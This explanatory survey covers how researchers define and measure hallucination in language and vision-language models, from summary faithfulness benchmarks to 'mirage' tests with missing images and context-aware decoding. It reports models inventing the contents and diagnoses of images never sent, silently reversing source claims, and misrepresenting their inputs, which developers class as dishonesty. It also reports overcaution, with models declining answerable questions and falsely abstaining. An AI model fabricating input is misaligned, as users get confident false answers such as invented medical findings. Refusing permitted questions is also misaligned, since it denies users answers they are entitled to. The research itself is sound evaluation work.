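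The strictest definition compares the summary only with its source. Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. A sports report may need background knowledge, however, so they call a hallucination "acceptable" if it is factual and improves the summary. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of frontier models, uses their annotations in a test where a model reads 1,250 XSum articles and summaries and answers whether each summary is faithful.

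Bang and colleagues instead ask whether an output is consistent with the model's input or training data. If a model's training data ended in September 2023, "Tokyo" is an outdated answer to the question of where the latest Summer Olympics took place, but it is not a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be an extrinsic hallucination, because the city has never hosted the games and the training data should not suggest otherwise. Repeating a common falsehood learned from the training data is also not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues separate these problems because they need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is uncertain prevents hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge. Supplying recent documents can correct outdated facts.

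The HalluLens benchmark has three new tests of extrinsic hallucination. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so the tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most models were trained on it.

- PreciseWikiQA asks 5,000 short questions, which a language model writes from Wikipedia pages.
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply, and checks each claim in the reply against Wikipedia.
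- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and counts how often the model treats them as real.

New questions for each evaluation make it harder for models to memorise the answers. The table gives results for five of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong when it answered | Correct, all short questions | Supported claims in long answers | Invented things accepted as real |
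|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct short answers, but it was wrong on about 43% of all the questions. Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on about 12%, because it declined to answer more than half. Which model is preferable therefore depends on how much a user minds refusals.

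The first two tests show how hard the definition is to apply. They count an answer as a hallucination if Wikipedia does not support it, which an ordinary factuality test could also do. Only the questions about nonexistent things clearly go beyond the training data.

Other researchers count factual errors as hallucinations and divide hallucinations into two kinds. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for example, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which depart from the facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. Bang and colleagues object that this split ignores the training data. However, a reader can check a summary against its article and an encyclopedia, but cannot check what the model learned.

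*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice determines what a benchmark measures. The study uses one dataset for claims that a source document does not support and the HalluLens tests for questions without a document.

### A single definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first circulated in December 2025, try to cover all these cases with one formula. They argue that every definition assumes some "reference world" against which to judge an output, and that researchers should say which one they mean. The definition has five parts:

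- W, the reference world, consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of interaction (such as instructions and dialogue), and rules for which states and histories can occur together.
- V(W, x) is the part of that world relevant to the input x and available to the model.
- P is the conflict policy, which says which source wins if two disagree.
- C(y) is the set of separate claims in the output y.
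- T(x, c) labels a claim c true, false or unknown, given W and P.

An output hallucinates if and only if T labels at least one claim in C(y) false.

In their summarisation example, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A summary gives the correct revenue but says it exceeded expectations. The reference world is the set of facts in the article, the model can see the whole article, and the policy is that outside knowledge does not override the article. The claim about expectations is therefore false, and the summary contains a hallucination.

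Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean an incorrect picture of the world. They exclude cases where a model has a correct picture but chooses a bad plan, or bluffs because its training rewarded confident answers. Their formula cannot distinguish bluffs from hallucinations, because it uses only the claims in the output, and both can contain the same false claim.

They also reply to researchers who see hallucination mainly as misplaced confidence. A web agent that does not know a page has a "Submit" button can avoid a false statement by admitting uncertainty, but it still cannot complete the task. They tell those who expect better retrieval to solve the problem that a model can misread a document it has retrieved. They concede that someone still has to divide the output into claims, that a conflict policy can be subjective, and that open-ended questions have no complete reference world.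 Games such as chess avoid the last difficulty because a program can check every claim against the board.

### Four sentences, different labels

The article about Juncker reports a plan to distribute 120,000 additional asylum seekers among EU countries. Suppose it says nothing about his career, and a model whose training data ended in 2018 summarises it today. Juncker was prime minister of Luxembourg, not Belgium, and left the Commission presidency in 2019. The four sentences below are invented examples of summary sentences.

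| Sentence in the summary | Source support only | Bang and colleagues | Factuality and faithfulness | Liu and colleagues, with the article as the reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plan covers 12,000 asylum seekers." | Intrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Both kinds | False, so a hallucination |
| "Mr Juncker's first name is Jean-Claude." | Extrinsic hallucination | Not extrinsic, since the training data supports it | Faithfulness hallucination | Unknown, so not a hallucination |
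| "He is a former prime minister of Belgium." | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Both kinds | Unknown, so not a hallucination |
| "He is the current Commission president." | Extrinsic hallucination | Out of date, but not extrinsic | Both kinds | Unknown, so not a hallucination |

Only the wrong number is a hallucination under every definition. The first name is true and the model could easily have learned it, but under the strict definition it belongs to the same class as the invented Belgian career. Bang and colleagues separate the outdated job from the invented one, although a reader would find both false. How they would classify the additions is not entirely clear, because in one place they describe intrinsic hallucination as including content that the input does not support, which would make all three additions intrinsic.

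The last column depends on a choice that Liu and colleagues leave to the evaluator. If the reference world also contains real-world facts, the claims about Belgium and the current presidency become false, while the first name becomes true. If the evaluator treats everything missing from the article as false, all four sentences are hallucinations, as under the strict definition. The formula therefore does not settle whether true additions count as hallucinations, but evaluators who use it have to state their position.

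### How researchers check for support

An entailment model estimates whether an article implies a summary, contradicts it or does neither. Maynez and colleagues compared such a model's scores with their annotators' judgments using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put summaries in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 for the entailment model and no more than 0.20 for ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When the researchers used entailment to choose among the four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

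Maynez and colleagues warned that a system can earn a perfect score on such a measure by copying the article's first sentence. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings of 51 clinical-trial summaries and found a correlation of 0.30. The scores and ratings agreed least on unsupported claims, because the scores did not reliably detect plausible statements unrelated to the source.

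Many researchers now use a prompted large language model as the judge. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes two ways such a judge disagreed with people about interpretations of quoted remarks. It gave low scores to inferences that the human raters accepted, on the grounds that the text did not state them explicitly. It also gave top scores to answers that repeated the topic of a remark but barely interpreted it. One remedy is to show the judge examples of human labels before it decides. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) develops a judge of this kind, called FaithJudge.

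Human labels are imperfect too. Most benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but collect only one human verdict per summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators follow that rule. Five language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and the researchers compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest and average sentence scores. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to accept a summary when most of it is right.

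The model judges also made mistakes, disagreeing with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The researchers therefore looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences and found 61 unfaithful. These disputed summaries made up 2% of those that people had called faithful on one benchmark and 40% on another, so the quality of human labels varies widely. A detector that agrees closely with these labels may miss the same errors.

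All these checks compare two texts, so they measure whether the source supports the output, not whether the output depends on the source. The difference matters especially for news, because a model's training data may include the story or another report of the same event. When Maynez and colleagues describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that ignores the source, they infer a cause from the finished text. The first name in the Juncker summary is extrinsic, but the surname in the article probably prompted it.

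### Results for recent models

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a public leaderboard for summaries. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology, and tells it to use only the article and not to infer anything. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% in December 2024 on an older and easier set of articles. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger reasoning models had higher rates, with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. These models are no longer the newest, and the figures depend on a single detector. Some of the failures may be sensible inferences, which the instructions forbid but many readers would accept.

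Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports separately how often a model answers. The hallucination rate can mislead without the answer rate. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), ChatGPT-5-mini got near-perfect faithfulness scores on some tasks when it was instructed not to make anything up, but only because it declined to answer questions it should have answered.

Small models make many more errors in specialised work. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge clinical summaries by two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. Claude marked about 38% of the passages in each model's summaries as unfaithful.

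Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, looked for summaries with undisclosed corrections to the source. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of research announcements. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one document and conflicts with it in the other. A faithful summary should report the claim its document makes in both cases, though it may add a separate disclaimer.

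Every model tested was less faithful to the conflicting version of a document. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting the claim faithfully for 66.7% of the conflicting versions and about 99% of the others. Asking models to reason first often made them less faithful to the conflicting versions. Llama-3.1-70B's rate fell from 69.6% to 54.3%.

The documents in each pair differ in only one claim, so their length, subject or style cannot explain the gap. This experiment therefore comes closer than a leaderboard score to testing whether a summary depends on its document, although the judge still compares each summary only with its own document.

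Zahraei and colleagues do not call these failures hallucinations, a word they reserve for inventing content absent from the source. Maynez and colleagues would have called a reversed claim an intrinsic hallucination. A refusal is also easier for a reader to notice than a silently reversed claim. On documents about safety and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by refusing (46.6% of cases) and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed 6.2% of such claims before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 46.9% afterward.

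## Images that were never provided: removing the input altogether

Zahraei and colleagues changed one claim in a document to see whether the summary changed with it. A blunter test is to remove the input. A transcription program given silence should write nothing, but Whisper often wrote "thank you". Similarly, a model asked about a picture it never received should reply that there is no picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading vision-language models, which accept both images and text, usually describe one anyway.

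### Two hundred questions without pictures

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers send only the text of each question and give no hint that an image is missing. If a question also makes sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they add "Answer based on the image."

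GPT-5 then checks whether each reply mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that do neither. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60%. The researchers then added an instruction of a kind common in benchmark tests, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With it, most models had rates between 90% and 100%.

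The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both using the right anatomical terms.

These results come from developer APIs. In ordinary chat windows, the same models more often responded that the image was missing, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirage rates back up. A model might reasonably rely on this false line, but a failed upload could easily produce the same combination of a listed attachment and no image.

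Without providing any images, Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe five kinds of medical image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged the model to name a disease, and the researchers ran this experiment on only one model. In one of their Phantom-0 examples, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray was clear.

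### Why they don't call it hallucination

Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for invented details within a valid task, such as a made-up citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photo. In a mirage, the model behaves as if it had received an image and bases the rest of the conversation on that false premise, which they call a false epistemic frame. They add that a mirage can still include a correct answer, such as the right diagnosis for a scan the model never received.

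If nobody sent a scan, any description of a white patch on it is a fabrication in the sense used here, even if the diagnosis is right. A separate name for this is useful because checking the diagnosis against the patient's records would not reveal the fabrication.

### The mirage score

Benchmarks for vision-language models consist of images with questions about them. To find out how much of a benchmark score depends on the images, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks twice, once normally and once with the images removed and the prompts unchanged:

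mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model kept an average of 70% to 80% of its accuracy across the benchmarks when the images were removed. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The study also gives how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The percentages and scores below are calculated from those counts.

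| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
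| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro's figures are hard to reconcile with the headline results. To average 70% over all six benchmarks, it would need about 90% on the other three. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but on MicroVQA Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

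The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, has only yes/no questions in this study, so a model that is right 80% of the time with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/80, or 62.5%, despite learning nothing from the text. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing scores 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score on MicroVQA from 71% to 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. All three models still did clearly better than chance without the images, so they could infer many answers from the text of the questions.

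### How much the questions give away

The most striking evidence comes from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those in the benchmark. Qwen released the original model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

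The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence of skill in reading X-rays. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to follow which wordings, whereas the radiologists had to look at the scans. The experiment shows that ReXVQA's text contains strong patterns, but not whether the larger models exploit them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training.

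Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, and it scored lower on all of them than when they removed the images without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subject categories, higher with explicit guessing in five, and tied in two. Screening by explicit guesses would therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer from text.

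The researchers suggest that the model works in two different ways and is more cautious when asked to guess. Another possibility is that the instructions interfered with its answers, because the guessing prompt contains an instruction to answer from the image, followed by a statement that the image is gone. The researchers tested one model with one wording, and they acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from its behaviour.

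### Does a model ignore the images it does receive?

A high score without images shows that a benchmark's questions are guessable, but it doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "do not claim that models never use images". A doctor who hears that a heavy smoker has lost weight and is coughing blood may guess lung cancer before seeing the X-ray, but will still look at it and may reach the same diagnosis. The same problem arises with text, because a model can have memorized a fact that also appears in its context.

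Their remedy for guessable benchmarks, B-Clean, gives some evidence on the question. It has three main steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Lucky guesses alone would account for a good part of this. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would remove those questions.

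A cleaned benchmark keeps only questions that the model failed without images, so a model that ignored its images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2%, GPT-5.1 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Random variation between runs cannot plausibly explain scores this high on four-option questions, so the images must have changed many answers.

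On MicroVQA, by contrast, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of the remaining 240 questions right with the images, which is worse than random guessing. The images may be too hard to interpret, or the wording of these questions may point towards a wrong answer that the model keeps even when it can see the image. B-Clean cannot distinguish these explanations, because it keeps exactly the questions on which text-based guesses fail.

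For the same reason, a lower score on a cleaned benchmark does not mean that the original score was inflated by the same amount. Some of the discarded questions were probably easy to answer from either the text or the image. Cleaning also changed which models ranked second and third on two of the three benchmarks, but the margins were about five and ten questions, so the new rankings deserve caution. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only comparable among the models used for the cleaning.

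### One failure or two?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for signs that the models were ignoring an image they had been given. They argue that "mirage" covers two failures, which they call textual bias and a spurious image. In the first, the model answers from the wording of the question without using visual information. In the second, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

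Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it needed an image when none was provided, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage". They dropped the remaining cases as ambiguous. They call the label a proxy. It can't establish that the model ignored the image, because a model that examines an image and finds what it would have guessed also counts as mirage-like.

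To keep the wording from giving the label away, they had another model rephrase each question four times. When one version led to a mirage-like reply and another led to a non-mirage reply about the same image, the two formed a matched pair. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal values. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only the words of the replies. Guessing would score 50%.

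| Model | Classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Internal values | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct | Internal values | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct | Words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The probes always beat the word classifier, though sometimes only slightly. A different probe, which used the change in internal values when the image was added, reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. These high scores are less surprising because the labels also come from comparing the runs with and without the image.

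The argument for two failures starts from the better results on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images. If mirages on VQA-RAD are nearly all of one kind, a probe should find them easily, whereas a mixture of kinds would confuse it. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore measured how much the text of a question helps the model:

Prior Harnessing Index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

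This is the log-probability difference from the opening section, with the question in place of the document. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, an MMMU-Pro question typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times more probable, while a VQA-RAD question makes it a third less probable. The text of VQA-RAD questions seems to help little, so Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the model is relying on a spurious image.

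That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that gets little help from the text could also just guess "no". GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. But the share was nearly the same for VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage replies, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. If questions that need an image and questions that don't involved different failures, training separate probes for the two groups should have helped, but it didn't. The researchers also found traces of mirages only in the language model, not in the parts that first process the image.

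Ben-Levi and colleagues present their account of the two failures as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing a model's internal values and observing the effect on its answers. If they are right, cleaning up the text of benchmarks and training data would reduce only one of the two failures.

### Why training tolerates a model that ignores the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train these models. In training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and its loss is the average of −log p(correct answer A | Q, V). The loss falls as the model gives correct answers more probability.

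The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The gap between them is called the conditional mutual information:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The difference between the lowest possible loss with and without the image equals the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer from adding the image, calculated using the true probabilities in both cases. If the answer is usually predictable from the question alone, this difference is small, and a model that doesn't use the image can have almost the lowest possible loss.

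Suppose every training question is "Is there a fracture?", the answer is "no" for 95% of the X-rays, and the X-ray always shows the correct answer. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 misses every fracture, but its loss is only 0.20 nats. If half of the X-rays showed fractures, a model that ignored them would have a loss of at least 0.69 nats, more than three times as much.

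The argument doesn't show that training produces models that ignore the image. Ignoring it raises the loss only slightly, but any increase still favours using the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of these models is trained extensively on text before it is given any images, so it starts out good at answering from the question alone. The benefit of images also varies. In the ten domains they studied, including radiology, documents and video, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

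The second part of Ahmed and colleagues' account is that ordinary training data pair each question with its own image, so the loss never penalises a model for answering about a blank or unrelated one. They suppose that the model then fills in the most likely image for the question. This would explain the skew towards disease, since medical images often enter collections because they show something noteworthy. However, the experiments do not directly test the assumption that the model fills in an image.

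### Training with blank and wrong images

Their method, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to match a question with its own image rather than with other images. In the second, the model sees each question four times:

- with the correct image, where it should answer
- with a blank image, where it should say that the image is blank
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray, where it should decline
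- with a wrong image from a different domain, where it should also decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on 3,000 questions in these four versions. They trained some models more than once with different random seeds, which produced 15 trained models in all. On 1,000 new questions, the original models treated a blank or wrong image as if it supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%.

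The judge in this experiment also read a caption of the image actually shown, so a reply that correctly described the wrong image did not count as a mirage. On 420 replies that humans also judged, it flagged 95.7% of the mirages, but only 60.4% of the replies it flagged were mirages. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower than the measured ones, both before and after training.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results over four seeds depended heavily on the kind of image.

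| Image shown | Mirage rate before training | Mirage rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from a different domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The training helped least when the model was given another patient's X-ray. A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but another patient's X-ray looks much like the right one. A misfiled scan is also a likely mistake in a hospital.

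The drawback is false abstention, in which the model declines to answer a question about a correct image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across the four seeds (range 3.5% to 25.0%). The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most false abstention. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced its mirage rate to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid questions. Prompting alone led to more false abstention for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a separate test set, an instruction to abstain when necessary cut mirages to 7.0% but produced 38.0% false abstention.

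Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the claim about missing training examples. Training it only on questions with their correct images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate was still 91.6% for both kinds of wrong image. When the researchers instead trained the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images, the rate was still 77.3%. The model evidently needs training examples in which it should decline because of the image itself.

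The first stage has weaker support. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images cannot achieve the best score on a particular training objective, which contrasts the right image with wrong ones. But when they trained a model on that objective, its mirage rate stayed near the original level. Their main experiments used a version of the first stage that compares internal representations instead. Without the second stage, this version raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

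Training the model to decline also did not make it better at reading valid images. HallusionBench uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on what an image shows, and accuracy there was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, well within the margin of error. On MMStar, a general benchmark, the mirage rate on newly constructed blank and wrong images fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged. Training can therefore teach a model to detect when an image doesn't fit the question without making its answers depend more on the details of images that do fit.

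### Missing inputs in developers' own tests

AI companies publish reports on the testing of new models, called system cards, and some of these reports now include tests with missing inputs. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI removed the charts and counted how often the model still attempted an answer, which OpenAI classes as deception.

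| Instructions about the format of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over reporting that the chart was missing. If an answer may contain only an integer, it can't also say that there is no chart. The strict format accounts for part of the increase, but even with lenient instructions the newer model attempted an answer about 20 percentage points more often than the older one. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly. Its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%, while that of a TIDE-trained version rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

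Anthropic tests for "input hallucinations", in which a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company uses two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that requires tools the model does not have, such as reading files or running code. Prompts in the other set are missing an attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder.

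*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives the percentages of replies without such a hallucination. With missing material, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and Mythos Preview 93.8%. With missing tools, they scored 89.5% and 84.8%. Opus 4.7 thus misrepresented its input in about one in twelve cases of missing material. These hallucination rates are far below those on Phantom-0, but the prompts differ, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the newer models are better at noticing a missing image.

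Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. The finding comes from an automated audit in which other Claude models tested it in about 4,100 simulated sessions and scored its behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the scenarios chosen.

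## Passages altered to contradict memory: context-aware decoding

A model that answers correctly without an image may have guessed from the question, and it may still use the image when it has one. With text, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by altering a passage to contradict what the model learned in training. The model then gives a different answer depending on whether it uses the passage or recalls the fact from training.

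### How NQ-Swap works

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built such passages from Natural Questions, a collection of real questions with passages that answer them. Later researchers call the altered version NQ-Swap. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
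2. For each question, pick a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the collection.
3. Put this substitute in place of the original answer wherever it occurs in the passage.
4. Give a model the question and the altered passage, and record whether it gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917. The altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. A model that follows the altered passage should answer "Taiwan", but the model in the example still answered "Germany".

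The swaps are imperfect. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so even a careful reader would miss some of the substitutes.

Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

They count only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Their main model, a version of Google's T5 trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither passage, which the ratio excludes. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

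Some of this reliance on memory came from training. The T5 model had been trained with one retrieved passage per question, which doesn't always contain the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained with many passages per question and found a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions. Models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. This resembles the argument about images, that training barely penalises a model for ignoring an input it seldom needs.

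### From a ratio to a decoding rule

Context-aware decoding makes a model follow its passage more closely without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without. If c is the passage, x the question and y a candidate for the next token, the new probability of y is proportional to

p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

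Both probabilities also depend on the words the model has already written. The ratio in brackets is how many times more probable the passage makes the token, and its logarithm is the log-probability difference described in the opening section. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and when it is zero, the model writes as usual.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

(1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x)

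A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A token's logit differs from its log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token at that step, and the rescaling removes any such constant. Logits can therefore replace the log-probabilities:

new p(y | c, x) = softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | c, x) − α logit(y | x)]

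If the passage makes no difference to any token, the two runs agree and the formula returns the original probabilities.

The paper's example is the question of how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The passage lists victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA, an open model from Meta, answers "Two", which was right until 2022. For comparison, suppose someone asks the same question about Uruguay, which has won two, and supplies a passage with the correct number. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

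| Question and method | "Two" | "Three" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, with the passage | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Argentina, without the passage | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Argentina, context-aware decoding | 0.10 | **0.89** | 0.01 |
| Uruguay, with the passage | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Uruguay, without the passage | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Uruguay, context-aware decoding | **0.71** | 0.28 | 0.01 |

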